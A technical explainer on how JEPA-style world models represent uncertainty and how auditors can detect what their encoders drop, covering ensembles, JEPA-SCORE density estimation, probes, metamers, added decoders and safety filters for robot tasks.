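A predictor trained on data from a busy fork can learn the 70/30 split, but its distribution may be badly wrong in snow if the training data contained no snow. It still outputs a mean and a spread there, but no training example penalised it for making the spread too narrow in snow.

An ensemble is the usual way to estimate this epistemic uncertainty. Engineers train several predictors on the same data, each from different random starting weights, and compare their outputs. Where data are plentiful, the predictors should converge on similar answers. Where data are missing, they have to extrapolate and tend to disagree. If predictor m gives a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance $v_m$, and $\bar\mu$ is the average of the M means, the total variance is

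$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} v_m + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} (\mu_m - \bar\mu)^2$$

The average of the predicted variances estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of the predicted means estimates epistemic uncertainty. At the familiar fork, five predictors might all give a mean of −0.4 and a variance of 0.84, so they don't disagree. In the snow, their means might be −0.9, −0.5, 0, 0.4 and 1.0, and the variance of these means adds 0.44 to the total uncertainty. A cautious planner can add this disagreement as a penalty when scoring an action, to avoid situations for which the predictors lack training data.

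If the predictors are ordinary JEPA predictors that don't output variances, their disagreement is the only measure of their uncertainty. At the familiar fork, they would all output −0.4 and agree completely, even though the next car could go either way.

*VJEPA* suggests that drawing samples from one probabilistic model does a similar job to an ensemble, with less computation and fewer calibration problems. But the two methods measure different things. Samples show the spread that one predictor has learned, so if that predictor is wrongly confident about the snow, its samples will all agree, however many are drawn. The noisy-television experiment did not include an ensemble, so it doesn't test the suggestion.

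One of Huang's designs estimates epistemic uncertainty with a Gaussian process instead of an ensemble. The process compares a new context with every stored training example, and its uncertainty rises as the similarity falls. Suppose individual outcomes at a fork vary around an average direction with a noise variance of 1, and the estimate of that average also starts with a variance of 1. If all N stored cars approached in exactly the same way, the variance of the average falls to 1/(N + 1), which is 0.33 after two cars and 0.0001 after 10,000. This distinguishes the two-car model from the 10,000-car model. However, exact computation grows with the cube of N, so ten times as many examples take a thousand times as much work.

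Both approaches depend on the encoder. If it gives a snowy road the same representation as a dry one, every predictor in the ensemble receives a familiar input, and their predictions agree. The Gaussian process has thousands of similar examples, so its variance is tiny.

Training a separate encoder for each member would make it less likely that they all miss the snow, but their predictions would be hard to compare. Two equally good encoders may arrange the same information along different axes, so their outputs could differ in every number even when both models predict that the car will go left. The engineers would first have to convert the predictions into a shared quantity, such as the car's position.

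### Calibrated about the representation

Apart from Var-JEPA's reconstruction terms, every method so far assigns probabilities only to differences that the encoder preserves. In the earlier entropy formula, these methods describe the represented uncertainty $H(S_Y|X)$ but not the unrepresented uncertainty $H(Y|S_Y, X)$. They assign no probability to a pedestrian whom the encoder drops completely, as with the dropped traffic light.

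Partial loss is more misleading, because the model does give a probability. Suppose a pedestrian steps out in 2 clips out of 100, but the encoder registers only half of them and represents the rest as an empty road. A perfectly trained predictor gives a 1% probability to the "pedestrian" region of representation space, and over thousands of clips the representation falls in that region 1% of the time. The model is calibrated about its representation, even though the real risk of a pedestrian stepping out is 2%.

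Checking the 1% against more encoded clips won't reveal the problem. The same faulty encoder produces both the forecast and the outcome, so the two will always match. The check has to use outcomes from another source, such as human labels or a separate pedestrian detector.

Merged categories cause a similar problem. An encoder might represent "something small in the road" without separating a plastic bag from a child's ball. If the model assigns this a 5% probability and such an object is there in 5% of those cases, the model is perfectly calibrated, but a planner still cannot determine whether braking hard is worth the risk of being hit from behind.

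A tester can compare generated videos directly with what happened. With a JEPA, the tester first has to map regions of representation space to events in the world, and any errors in that mapping become part of the forecast.

### Can training shrink the stated uncertainty?

The encoder still has an incentive to drop whatever is hard to predict, even when the model predicts a distribution. Dropping the pedestrian at the fork from the representation improves the best achievable score by 0.08 bits and also lowers the model's stated uncertainty.

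Continuous representations allow an even simpler trick. Dividing every number by ten multiplies the density by ten per component, which improves the score by 3.3 bits per component without improving the predictions. Huang found an extreme case in the joint Gaussian model. If training computes the covariance matrix C from the same batch that it scores, the part of the loss that measures fit equals half the number of components, whatever the encoder does. The encoder can then reduce only $\frac{1}{2}\log|C|$, which it does by shrinking every representation towards zero. Huang's remedies include reversing the sign of that term, so that training rewards spread-out representations.

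In both S-JEPA and VJEPA, the target encoder is a slowly updated running average of the context encoder. Training cannot directly make the target encoder's outputs easier to predict, but the target encoder gradually comes to omit what the context encoder omits. Giakoumoglou and colleagues state that their KL term does not constrain the encoders' outputs.

VJEPA includes a proof that an encoder cannot be optimal if it gives every context the same representation. The proof assumes that the target encoder gives different outputs for different inputs. But the target encoder is a running average of the context encoder, so if the context encoder kept giving every input the same output, the target encoder would eventually do so too, and the assumption would fail. The proof also covers only total collapse, so it doesn't rule out an encoder that represents the road but omits the pedestrian.

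A KL term towards a standard bell curve does prevent shrinking, but it has an awkward side effect. Gögl and Yau use a known identity to split its average into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(s|x)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q(s)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big) + I(x; s)$$

Here $q(s)$ is the distribution of representations over all inputs, and $I(x; s)$ is the information that a representation contains about its input. The term therefore penalises the encoder for keeping information. It reaches zero when the encoder maps every input to the same standard normal distribution, so that the representation contains no information about the input.

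Gögl and Yau's simulation shows how much the other terms matter. Each artificial context came from one of two clusters, and they tested whether a linear probe could identify the cluster from the target's representation. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

| Training objective | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full Var-JEPA | 99.3% |
| Without reconstruction | 54.3% |
| Without reconstruction, with SIGReg | 82.1% |
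| With reconstruction, without KL terms | 98.4% |

Without reconstruction, the model lost nearly all the information about the clusters. Yet its context representations scored better on the usual measure. Their divergence from a standard normal distribution was 0.015, compared with about 0.1 for the best versions that kept reconstruction. SIGReg recovered much of the information, but not all.

Reconstruction thus gave the strongest protection in this test, but the clusters strongly affected the observations. A distant pedestrian or a small traffic light would add little to the reconstruction error. Weighting reconstruction heavily enough to preserve such small details would also make the encoder use much more of its capacity on leaves.

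## Can the probability of an input be recovered from a trained JEPA?

All the probabilistic designs above change how a JEPA trains or what it outputs. *Gaussian Embeddings* (Balestriero, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) argues that an ordinary JEPA already learns the probability density of its training data, although it isn't explicitly trained to do so. The paper's formula, JEPA-SCORE, extracts this density from a trained encoder in a few lines of code. If it works, an operator could check whether an input, such as a snowy road, resembles much of the model's training data.

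### How stretching reveals density

The argument starts from the anti-collapse term, which pushes representations to spread out evenly. Real data are denser in some regions than in others, so the encoder has to stretch the dense regions and compress the sparse ones. The amount of stretching at a point therefore reveals the density there.

Suppose each observation is a single number x, which falls between 0 and 1 with probability 0.8 and between 1 and 2 with probability 0.2, evenly within each interval. An encoder can spread its representations evenly from 0 to 1 by assigning 80% of that range to the first interval. It then maps x to 0.8x in the first interval and to 0.8 + 0.2(x − 1) in the second. The slopes, 0.8 and 0.2, are the probability densities of x in the two intervals. Someone with the encoder but none of the data could work out that inputs in the first interval are four times as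 common as those in the second.

For an encoder with many inputs and outputs, the Jacobian takes the place of the slope. It is a table of how much each number in the representation changes when each pixel value changes slightly. Its singular values $\sigma_k$ are the factors by which the encoder stretches or shrinks small changes along perpendicular directions. JEPA-SCORE adds up their logarithms:

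$$\text{JEPA-SCORE}(x) = \sum_k \log \sigma_k(J_f(x))$$

In the example there is only one singular value, the slope, so the scores are ln 0.8 = −0.22 and ln 0.2 = −1.61.

The theory assumes that representations follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), but JEPA-SCORE treats them as evenly spread. Balestriero and colleagues justify this by noting that nearly all draws from a Gaussian with K dimensions lie about equally far from its centre, so they are spread almost evenly over a sphere. With K = 800, the logarithm of the Gaussian density still varies from point to point with a standard deviation of 20, which JEPA-SCORE leaves out. The omission is probably minor, because the scores of real models vary by far more. In a related check on the generative model Glow, Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, found that the stretching term alone ranked images almost exactly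 as the full density did, with a rank correlation of 0.9975.

### Detail inside a level set

Each observation could also include a second number, a colour, that the encoder ignores. In the training data the colour always lies between 0 and 1, so an observation with a colour of 50 is unlike anything in the data. But changing the colour doesn't change the representation, so the only singular value is still the slope for x. The score is −0.22 or −1.61, the same as for an ordinary colour.

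Balestriero and colleagues acknowledge this limit in one of their lemmas, which states that the encoder learns the density only up to a rescaling within each level set. The reason is that the density of a representation s is a total over all the observations that share it:

$$p(s) = \int_{f(u)=s} \frac{p(u)}{\prod_k \sigma_k(J_f(u))}\, du$$

An even spread fixes this total, but not how the observations divide it among themselves.

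This can matter even if the encoder doesn't ignore a whole coordinate. In the earlier example with a single number x, the encoder could compute x in the first interval and 2 − x in the second, so that 0.3 and 1.7 get the same representation. The representations would be evenly distributed, because their total density would be 0.8/1 + 0.2/1 = 1 everywhere. But the encoder would neither stretch nor compress anything, so the score would be 0 for every input, although inputs in one interval are four times as common as in the other. Training could similarly teach an encoder to give a picture and its mirror image the same representation.

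Two observations in the same level set can also get different scores, because the score depends on how the encoder responds to small changes around each of them. A pedestrian whom the encoder leaves out of the representation might therefore change the score somewhat, but the theory gives no reason to expect the score to fall.

### What the theorem assumes about training

The main theorem extends this result to the full JEPA loss. It treats each training image as an original plus a random alteration, such as a crop or a mask, and shows that the density of the originals can be recovered. That density doesn't include the alterations, so if training shifts colours at random, the theorem gives no reason to expect a low score for an unusual colour.

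The theorem also assumes that training has fully minimised the loss, so that the prediction error is zero. The proof uses this to conclude that all altered versions of an image have the same representation. I-JEPA does not fit this assumption well, because its predictor receives the position of the hidden patch and can predict a different representation for each position.

Balestriero and colleagues ran their tests on synthetic data and still images. The theorem is harder to apply to forecasts because it assumes zero prediction error. At the fork, an encoder that represents the turn violates that assumption. To satisfy it, the encoder must give the same representation to inputs that differ only in unpredictable detail, and within such a level set the score need not follow the density.

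The Gaussian condition is also hard to meet. LeJEPA trains towards it explicitly, but *UR-JEPA* (2026) points out that this target pushes representations to fill every dimension even if the data have a simpler structure. SIGReg can also fail to detect unused dimensions, especially in larger representations, according to a calculation in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (2026). If representations use only half of their dimensions but have the right total variance, the variance along a random direction still averages 1. By the paper's formula, it typically differs from 1 by about 0.17 with 64 dimensions and about 0.04 with 1,024.

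### Evidence from synthetic data and photographs

Balestriero and colleagues first tested the idea on mixtures of Gaussians, for which they could calculate the true density. They trained encoders to produce Gaussian representations, using 64 to 512 input dimensions and 512 to 4,096 samples. The correlation between JEPA-SCORE and the true log-density ranged from 0.64 to 0.94, so the score accounted for 41% to 88% of the variation in log-density. More samples usually raised the correlation, but with 256 dimensions it fell from 0.83 to 0.69 when the number of samples doubled from 1,024 to 2,048. These results are good evidence that Gaussian representations carry information about density, but the experiment does not test the part of the theorem that involves prediction.

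They then scored 5,000 images from each of several datasets with I-JEPA, DINOv2 (which they count as a JEPA) and MetaCLIP, a model that matches images with text. Handwritten digits from MNIST and photographs of galaxies tended to score lower than ImageNet photographs. The difference was clearer for the models with larger training sets than for the I-JEPA trained only on ImageNet-1k. This is a little surprising, because digits and galaxies should be just as unfamiliar to a model trained only on everyday photographs.

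These results are presented as histograms, without detection rates or comparisons with other methods. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a more standard test, listing the AUROC of many detectors on nine pairs of datasets. The raw likelihood of a diffusion model averages 65% in that test, and two other methods reach 93%. Without such figures, it is unclear whether JEPA-SCORE detects unfamiliar photographs better than simpler methods do.

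Lu and colleagues suggest that the scores may reflect visual simplicity. They applied the same Jacobian formula to I-JEPA and DINOv2 and found that visually simple images tend to score higher. On CIFAR-10, I-JEPA's ranking had a correlation of 0.58 with a ranking by how small each image becomes as a JPEG file. On ImageNet, the correlations for I-JEPA, DINOv2 and a diffusion model were between 0.51 and 0.66. DINOv2 did not follow the pattern on CIFAR-10, perhaps because the researchers had to enlarge the tiny images so much.

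Image simplicity might explain one of the original findings. In ImageNet's bird classes, Balestriero and colleagues saw that high-scoring photographs showed birds in flight and low-scoring ones showed seated birds. A flying bird usually has plain sky behind it, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that such photographs are common.

Lu and colleagues also retrained generative models on very little data. After training on a single complicated picture, Glow ranked other images much as it had after training on all of CIFAR-10 (correlations of 0.84 and 0.89). Since the rankings were so similar, they can hardly reflect how common each kind of image was in the training data. Lu and colleagues did not retrain a JEPA this way, so the evidence against JEPA-SCORE is indirect.

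Simplicity cannot be the whole explanation either, because MNIST digits are about as simple as images get, and they scored low. In *Beyond Generative Priors*, Park and Um (2026) listed the 25 CIFAR-10 images with the lowest scores under DINOv2, and 21 were birds or planes, including many ostriches and stealth aircraft. They argue that these subjects are rare in the web images DINOv2 learned from. This is plausible, though a list of 25 pictures doesn't show how often ostriches occur in the training data.

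Le Lan and Dinh's objection about file formats applies here too, because the Jacobian measures stretching relative to pixel values.

### A test on rare cells

The best comparison with other detectors comes from biology. Karin, Bakulin and Yosef (2026), in *LeCellModel*, used the LeJEPA method to train small encoders on measurements of gene activity in single cells. They mixed resting white blood cells with a minority stimulated by a signalling molecule, IL-10 or IL-4, and tested whether the stimulated cells would get low scores without giving the model the labels. The table gives the AUROC of JEPA-SCORE and of the best of seven other methods for two types of white blood cell, CD14 and CD16 monocytes.

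| Stimulated cells | JEPA-SCORE, 1% stimulated | Best other method, 1% | JEPA-SCORE, 10% stimulated | Best other method, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IL-10, CD16 | 83.5% | 86.3% | 83.2% | 75.1% |
| IL-10, CD14 | 74.9% | 73.7% | 74.4% | 64.2% |
| IL-4, CD14 | 90.6% | 91.2% | 84.5% | 79.8% |
| IL-4, CD16 (weak response) | 66.7% | 77.5% | 69.0% | 66.7% |

JEPA-SCORE works as a detector here. It had the highest AUROC in every row when 10% of the cells were stimulated, but another method did better in three of the four rows when only 1% were. Each figure comes from a single training run.

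It is less clear that the score succeeded by measuring density. In both IL-10 rows, the score hardly changed when the stimulated cells became ten times as common. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because a tenfold increase adds just 2.3 to a log-density, and other differences between cells could be much larger.

Karin and colleagues also applied ordinary distance measures to the encoder's representations to look for cells far from the others. If the representations had been evenly spread, these measures should have done about as well as guessing. Instead, their AUROC was as low as 27%, because the encoder had packed the rare cells more tightly than the common ones. Karin and colleagues explain that a small group has little influence on SIGReg, which averages over a whole batch. The scores were therefore low partly because the representations didn't meet the theorem's condition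 of an even spread.

On a larger scale, the scores did follow frequency. Across human heart cell types, the average score for each type had a rank correlation of 0.86 with how common it was. Karin and colleagues treat the score as a relative measure, not a calibrated probability, and say they cannot yet separate the model's uncertainty from genuine rarity.

The amount of computation required is another obstacle for large models. Karin and colleagues estimate that computing the Jacobian takes about 2,000 times as many operations for a network with over 100 million parameters as for their small encoder. Park and Um found that the exact score took too much computation to guide an image generator, so they used only about the ten largest singular values.

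### Common inputs and probable futures

JEPA-SCORE has an advantage over prediction error because it doesn't require observing an outcome. A robot could in principle score the current camera image before acting and slow down if the image looked unfamiliar.

However, how common an input is differs from how predictable its future is. A snow-covered car park may be rare in the training data, yet its next two seconds are easy to predict because nothing moves. The fork may be a familiar scene in which the next turn is hard to predict. An ideal density score would be low for the car park and high for the fork, the reverse of how predictable their next two seconds are, which is what a planner needs to know.

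Scoring whole clips instead could in principle recover the odds. If two clips have the same beginning and the same leaves, but the car goes left in one and right in the other, the probability of the shared beginning cancels out, and perfect scores would differ by ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, the logarithm of the odds. But the Jacobian requires the actual pixels of both futures, which a JEPA doesn't generate. A difference of 0.85 would also be very hard to detect when scores vary by hundreds or thousands between images.

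The probability of a future therefore has to come from a predictor that outputs a distribution. *MDN-VJEPA* (2026), whose model predicts a mixture of possible futures, reports the likelihoods that several such models assign to future representations, but none for a standard JEPA.

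## How can an outsider find what a model has dropped?

Prediction errors, stated probabilities and density scores all depend on what the encoder keeps, so they cannot show an auditor what it has dropped. The auditor has to compare the representation with something outside the model, such as a label, an altered copy of the scene or a reading from another sensor.

*Probing the Latent World* (2026) points out that a JEPA has no pixel decoder, so people can't check its predictions by eye as they can with a generative model. The other ways of checking all need access to the model's representations, so they suit published models such as LeWorldModel better than a closed model in a commercial robot.

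### Probes for a named fact

A probe can test only for facts that the auditor chooses in advance and can label, such as whether a pedestrian is in the road.

High accuracy shows that the representation contains something correlated with the fact, but not necessarily the fact itself. If every pedestrian in the labelled clips is on a zebra crossing, the probe might only detect the crossing. Low accuracy is ambiguous too, because the encoder may have dropped the fact or stored it in a form the probe can't use. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* notes that a linear probe implicitly tests whether the representation is linear in the world's variables. A larger probe, such as the six-layer networks that Karmann and colleagues used on their games, makes a negative result more convincing.

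When a forecast goes wrong, a probe can also help locate the fault. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) trains a readout D to compute the physical state of the scene from representations of real observations. It then freezes D and applies it both to the representation $s_y$ of the real next observation and to the predicted representation $\hat s_y$:

$$E_{\text{repr}} = d(D(s_y), w), \qquad E_{\text{pred}} = d(D(\hat s_y), w)$$

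Here w is the true next state, and d is a squared error, scaled so that 1 is about as bad as always guessing the average. If both errors are 0.95 for a ball's position, the encoder has either lost the position or stored it in a form D can't recover, and a better predictor would not help. If $E_{\text{repr}}$ is 0.05 and $E_{\text{pred}}$ is 0.95, the encoder keeps the position but the predictor gets it wrong. The method requires the true state, which is easy to get from a simulator but hard on a real street.

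A fact that a probe recovers perfectly may still have little influence on a plan. *Spoofing the Latent State* (2026) points out that a fact can be easy to decode yet contribute little to the distance between representations. If moving a cup shifts the representation by 0.01 and changing the lighting shifts it by 3, a planner that measures distance will respond mostly to the lighting.

### Changing one thing in the scene

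A paired test avoids the zebra-crossing problem. The auditor makes two versions of a scene that differ in one respect, encodes both and measures the distance between the representations. If a clip gets the same representation with and without a pedestrian, the encoder has dropped the pedestrian from that scene.

Simulators allow very narrow changes. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) changes one component of one object's velocity at a chosen moment and leaves all positions and other velocities unchanged. It also verifies that the world model carries the change forward after receiving the altered observation.

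Zhu and colleagues used a looser comparison to diagnose the "laziness" they observed in LeWorldModel. In their scene, the agent has to steer a red ball to a target without hitting a white ball that bounces around by itself. For pairs of frames, they compared the distance between the representations with the distance each ball had moved. The rank correlation was 0.40 for the white ball and −0.0008 for the red one. The representations varied widely, so they had not collapsed, but the distances between them did not reflect the position of the ball the agent controlled. Adding a training term for the positions of both balls corrected this.

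Hristov and colleagues measured how far changing a video's hue shifted V-JEPA 2's representations, relative to the typical distance between unrelated videos. The ratio fell from about 57% in the first layer to about 8% in the last. A probe might still detect the 8% shift easily, as probes did with changes in colour and brightness at a middle layer. A small shift therefore shows that a feature contributes little to the distance between representations. Only a shift of zero shows that the encoder has dropped the feature, and only in the scene tested, because an encoder might represent a nearby pedestrian but not a distant one.

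Auditors can also run the test in reverse, by adding noise to a video and checking that its representation barely changes. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) shows why this can mislead. When the researchers corrupted the videos in one dataset, VideoPrism, an encoder trained partly to match videos with text, had the most stable representations of the encoders tested but lost the largest share of its classification accuracy. Its representations changed little, but they lost the small differences that separated similar categories.

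### Inputs the model cannot tell apart

Unlike probes and paired tests, model metamers let an auditor look for differences that a model drops without first naming a fact to test. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) produced inputs whose activations at a chosen stage of a network matched those of a natural image or sound, then asked people to recognise the generated inputs. A metamer for an encoder's output has the same encoding as the original, so any visible difference between the two is missing from that encoding.

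People often could not recognise metamers from the late stages of leading networks. Those who sorted such images into 16 classes did little better than guessing, according to *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), which applies the method to networks for graph data.

This is strong evidence that the networks discard differences obvious to people, but it is of limited use for judging safety on the road. A metamer that looks like static doesn't show that an encoder represents a child's ball and a leaf as the same thing. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) found that late-stage metamers can become recognisable if they have to match several networks at once. Much of the metamers' strangeness therefore comes from the peculiarities of a single network, which an auditor of that network wants to find.

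These studies examined perception networks, not world models. *Spoofing the Latent State* describes the nearest equivalent for LeWorldModel, an attack that makes the planner treat a goal image as if it showed a different scene. For an ordinary audit, it would probably be more useful to search recorded clips for pairs that look different to people but have nearly the same representation, because those scenes really occur.

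### Pictures from an added decoder

A decoder trained after the encoder lets people see a model's predictions, but its design affects what they see. Assran and colleagues trained one on V-JEPA 2's representations of real robot video, then used it to draw the predictions of V-JEPA 2-AC. The decoder produces a single image for each representation and is trained to minimise squared pixel error, so it draws the average of the images that fit the representation. Suppose an encoder drops a pedestrian who appears in 1 clip out of 100. The decoder would then draw an empty road with a 1% trace of a pedestrian, which nobody would notice.

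A diffusion decoder produces sharper pictures because it fills in missing detail. *RoboJEPA* (2026) uses one to turn predicted V-JEPA 2.1 representations into video. The world model can predict five steps per second, while the decoder outputs 20 frames per second, so the decoder must generate three frames between each pair of predictions. The paper says the decoder "imagines unseen motion". The sharpness of such a video is therefore not evidence of how much the representation contains.

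Even when a decoded prediction is clearly wrong, it can be hard to tell why. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026) added a decoder to a frozen LeWAM model and rendered its predictions as images for scenes with distractor objects. In PushT, the distractors were almost completely missing, which agreed with the linear probe results. In a block-lifting task, some were missing and others appeared in the wrong place. The paper attributes the misplaced blocks to the decoder, which is plausible, but an error in the predictor could have produced the same image.

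A diffusion decoder invents details that the representation lacks, so an auditor could look for dropped details by decoding the same representation many times. Only the details that the encoder dropped should vary between the pictures. If about 1 picture in 100 shows a pedestrian, whether or not the real clip contained one, the encoder has probably dropped the pedestrian. These pictures would be easier to interpret than metamers, though a badly trained decoder could also vary details that the representation does contain.

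### When the camera never recorded the danger

These checks all concern information lost in the encoder, but information can also be missing from the encoder's input. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) studies this problem with a real robot arm and two cooking-inspired tasks.

In the first task, the arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to keep the wax from going above 72°C. The arm had an ordinary camera and an infrared camera. The researchers trained Dreamer world models on 180 recordings of an operator moving the pan up and down, and trained a safety filter inside each model. The filter replaces an action from the robot's usual controller when it predicts that the action will lead to overheating. The usual controller always left the pan on the hotplate, so only the filter could prevent overheating.

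The filter with both cameras lifted the pan in all 20 trials, while the filter with only the ordinary camera failed to lift it in 17 of 20. The single-camera filter took over at a lower temperature on average than the two-camera filter, so reacting too late does not by itself explain the failures. The action it chose usually left the pan where it was.

This failure is not limited to JEPAs, since a Dreamer learns by reconstructing its observations. Wax can look much the same at 65°C and 73°C, so a model can reconstruct both images well without representing the difference in temperature. Even a perfect likelihood for camera images would not help, because the temperature is not part of the image. The researchers even trained the camera-only model with overheating labels taken from the infrared images. This is similar to training LeCun's proposed prediction heads, but it can do little when the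 input barely reveals the fact to be predicted.

In a simulated version, a vehicle heats up on a hot area, and the ordinary camera shows the damage only after the vehicle drives off. The filter with infrared images left the area before the vehicle overheated. The camera-only filter learned to keep the vehicle there, which kept damage out of the camera images but did not protect the vehicle, as in the example of the diamond in the vault.

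In the second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, and it had to avoid spilling. A camera can show spilled grains but not whether the bottle is full, while a touch sensor on the gripper gives some evidence of whether it is. This world model followed the design of DINO-WM, and a classifier estimated the probability of a spill from its predictions. The researchers let the arm spill a full bottle 50 times and recorded the estimate for the action sequence that caused each spill. The camera-only model put the probability below 20% for more than half of these sequences, compared with only one for the model with the touch sensor.

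### Measuring the missing information

Kim and colleagues also propose a way to detect such gaps before a robot is in use. Let L be the label "safe" or "unsafe" and O the observation. The mutual information between them is the amount by which the observation reduces uncertainty about the label:

$$I(L;O) = H(L) - H(L|O)$$

The true conditional entropy is hard to calculate, so they train a linear probe on the encoder's output to estimate the probability Q of each label. The probe's average score, $-\mathbb{E}\log Q(L|O)$, can't be lower than $H(L|O)$, which gives

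$$I(L;O) \ge H(L) + \mathbb{E}\log Q(L|O)$$

For example, suppose 10% of the observations are unsafe, so H(L) is 0.47 bits. A probe that always gives a 10% chance of danger scores 0.47 bits and shows no information, even though always answering "safe" would be right 90% of the time. If a probe scores 0.10 bits, the observation removes at least 0.37 bits of uncertainty, or 79% of the total.

| Task and sensor | Share of uncertainty removed | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
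|---|---|---|---|
| Wax, camera | 22% | 87.0% | 62.6% |
| Wax, infrared | 80% | 96.9% | 98.3% |
| Wax, both | 85% | 97.9% | 98.8% |
| Rice, camera | 96% | 99.4% | 98.8% |
| Rice, touch | 22% | 83.8% | 68.7% |
| Rice, both | 97% | 99.5% | 98.8% |

The ordinary camera looks adequate for the wax task at 87% accuracy, but the first column shows a serious gap. However, the estimate is only a lower bound, and a low value could mean that the camera missed the fact, that the encoder dropped it or that a linear probe couldn't read it. The researchers also had only 40 recordings for the wax test and kept four of them for the final evaluation.

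The camera scores 96% in the rice task because spilled grains are easy to see. This score measures whether the model can recognise a failure that is happening now, so the researchers also tested whether it can predict one. They gave each model three steps of history, let it predict 16 steps ahead and checked its safety forecasts against the recordings. In the wax task, the camera-only model wrongly forecast danger in 15% of cases, compared with 0.4% for the two-camera model. In one recording, the camera-only model forecast overheating even though the robot was lifting the pan off the heat. A filter trained on such predictions is unlikely to learn that lifting the pan prevents overheating.

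In the rice task, this second test barely revealed the problem. The models' overall F1 scores, which combine false alarms and misses, were 0.988 and 0.991. The difference appeared only when the models disagreed, and in those cases the one with the touch sensor was right about 75% of the time. An auditor who looked only at the overall scores would have approved the camera-only model, which then underestimated over half of the spills on the real robot.

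### Two repairs and their cost in caution

For the wax task, the researchers trained another model that received only ordinary camera images but also had to reconstruct the infrared images. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, without an infrared camera on the robot. The probe recovered no more information about the current safety label than before (15% of the uncertainty, compared with 22%), but the model got better at forecasting what actions would do, with the F1 score rising from 0.899 to 0.943. The filter had apparently learned that lifting the pan is safer than leaving it, but not how hot the wax was.

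The repaired filter therefore had to act early. The infrared images measure heat on a scale where 0.75 corresponds to the 72°C limit. The two-camera filter took over at an average of 0.70, and the repaired filter at 0.52, with about three times as much variation. If the scale is linear, these averages are roughly 71°C and 67°C. A cook using the robot with the repaired filter would often get a pan that was not hot enough.

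For the rice task, the researchers changed the predicted spill probability at which the robot stops pouring, without changing the model. They applied a method called conformal prediction to the 50 recorded spills to choose a threshold that should let through about 12% of the actions that cause a spill. The threshold was 24% for the model with the touch sensor but 2% for the camera-only model, because the camera-only model had assigned such low probabilities to real spills.

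| Bottle | Camera only: poured | Camera and touch: poured |
|---|---|---|
| Full (pouring causes a spill) | 14% | 14% |
| Empty (pouring is harmless) | 18% | 60% |

The camera-only robot became as safe as the other one by refusing nearly everything, including 82% of the harmless pours. The guarantee holds only if new attempts resemble the 50 recorded ones. Both repairs depended on the developers knowing what the camera missed. The repair for the wax needed infrared images, and the repair for the rice needed a set of recorded spills.

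### Scoring a prediction before the outcome

Other researchers try to detect wrong predictions in general, without naming a fact in advance. *MEND* gives a predicted representation a warning score before the real outcome is known. Its developers tested it on DINO-WM, which represents an image as 196 patches. They took pairs of consecutive real frames, added random noise to the second frame's representation and trained a network to remove the noise, given the first frame. Such a network learns a gradient, an arrow that points from any representation towards more probable ones. The warning score is the squared length of the arrow at the prediction $\hat s_y$:

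$$\mathcal{D} = \|\nabla \log q(\hat s_y \mid s_x)\|^2$$

Here q is the density of real next representations, slightly blurred by the noise. A long arrow means the prediction is unlike anything that normally follows the current frame. The part of the arrow for each patch shows where the prediction looks wrong.

The developers counted the half of predictions with the larger errors as wrong. In a navigation task called Wall, MEND's AUROC was 80%, compared with 65% for a single bell curve fitted to valid representations. In a maze task it was 69%, compared with 63%. MEND was better at locating errors in the maze, with an average precision of 87%, compared with 50% for guessing. Moving the prediction along the arrow reduced its error by 6.4% in Wall and 3.0% in the maze, which the paper presents as promising but not a solution.

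MEND trains without error labels, but standardising its score requires predictions known to be correct, and therefore some observed outcomes. The score also does not depend on the robot's action, so a prediction of an ordinary move to the right can pass even when the robot moves left. An attempt to catch such cases by inferring the action from the predicted change did no better than guessing (49%), because even wrong predictions were usually consistent with the action.

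MEND also assumes that wrong predictions lie away from the valid ones, and its tests used only worlds without chance. The fork shows how it could fail when chance is involved. If both turns are equally likely and the model predicts the average, 0, the prediction lies midway between the real outcomes at −1 and +1. The pulls towards the two roads cancel, so the arrow has no length and MEND gives a perfect score to a prediction that puts the car on the grass.

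### Correcting a safety estimate with live errors

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, use errors that the robot has just observed. They start with a safety filter like the one in the wax task. The filter relies on a safety value V, which estimates how close the robot will come to failure if it acts as safely as possible from now on. A value below zero means that failure is unavoidable. The filter learns V from the world model's predictions, so a model that is too optimistic makes V too high.

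At each step, Cao and Bansal measure the distance between the predicted representation and the one inferred from the new observation. They use these errors to set a radius r around the next prediction, and replace its safety value with the worst one inside that radius:

$$\bar V(\hat s_y) = \min_{\|z - \hat s_y\| \le r} V(z)$$

Suppose the prediction has a value of 0.30, the worst nearby value falls by 0.10 for each unit of distance, and the filter takes over at 0.15. With a radius of 1, the corrected value is 0.20 and the robot continues. If recent errors raise the radius to 2, the value falls to 0.10 and the filter takes over.

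The radius is set at a percentile of past errors, and that percentile adjusts as the robot works. In their tests it started at the 80th. Each error larger than the radius raised the percentile by 4 points and each smaller one lowered it by 1, so over time about one error in five exceeded the radius. They also used earlier recordings to cap the radius, so that the search would not reach representations that correspond to nothing real.

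In a simulation, a car entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The prediction error rose sharply, and the corrected filter steered the car away from an obstacle that it hit under the other filters. One of those filters used disagreement within an ensemble as a warning, but the ensemble's predictions agreed until the collision, even though they were all wrong.

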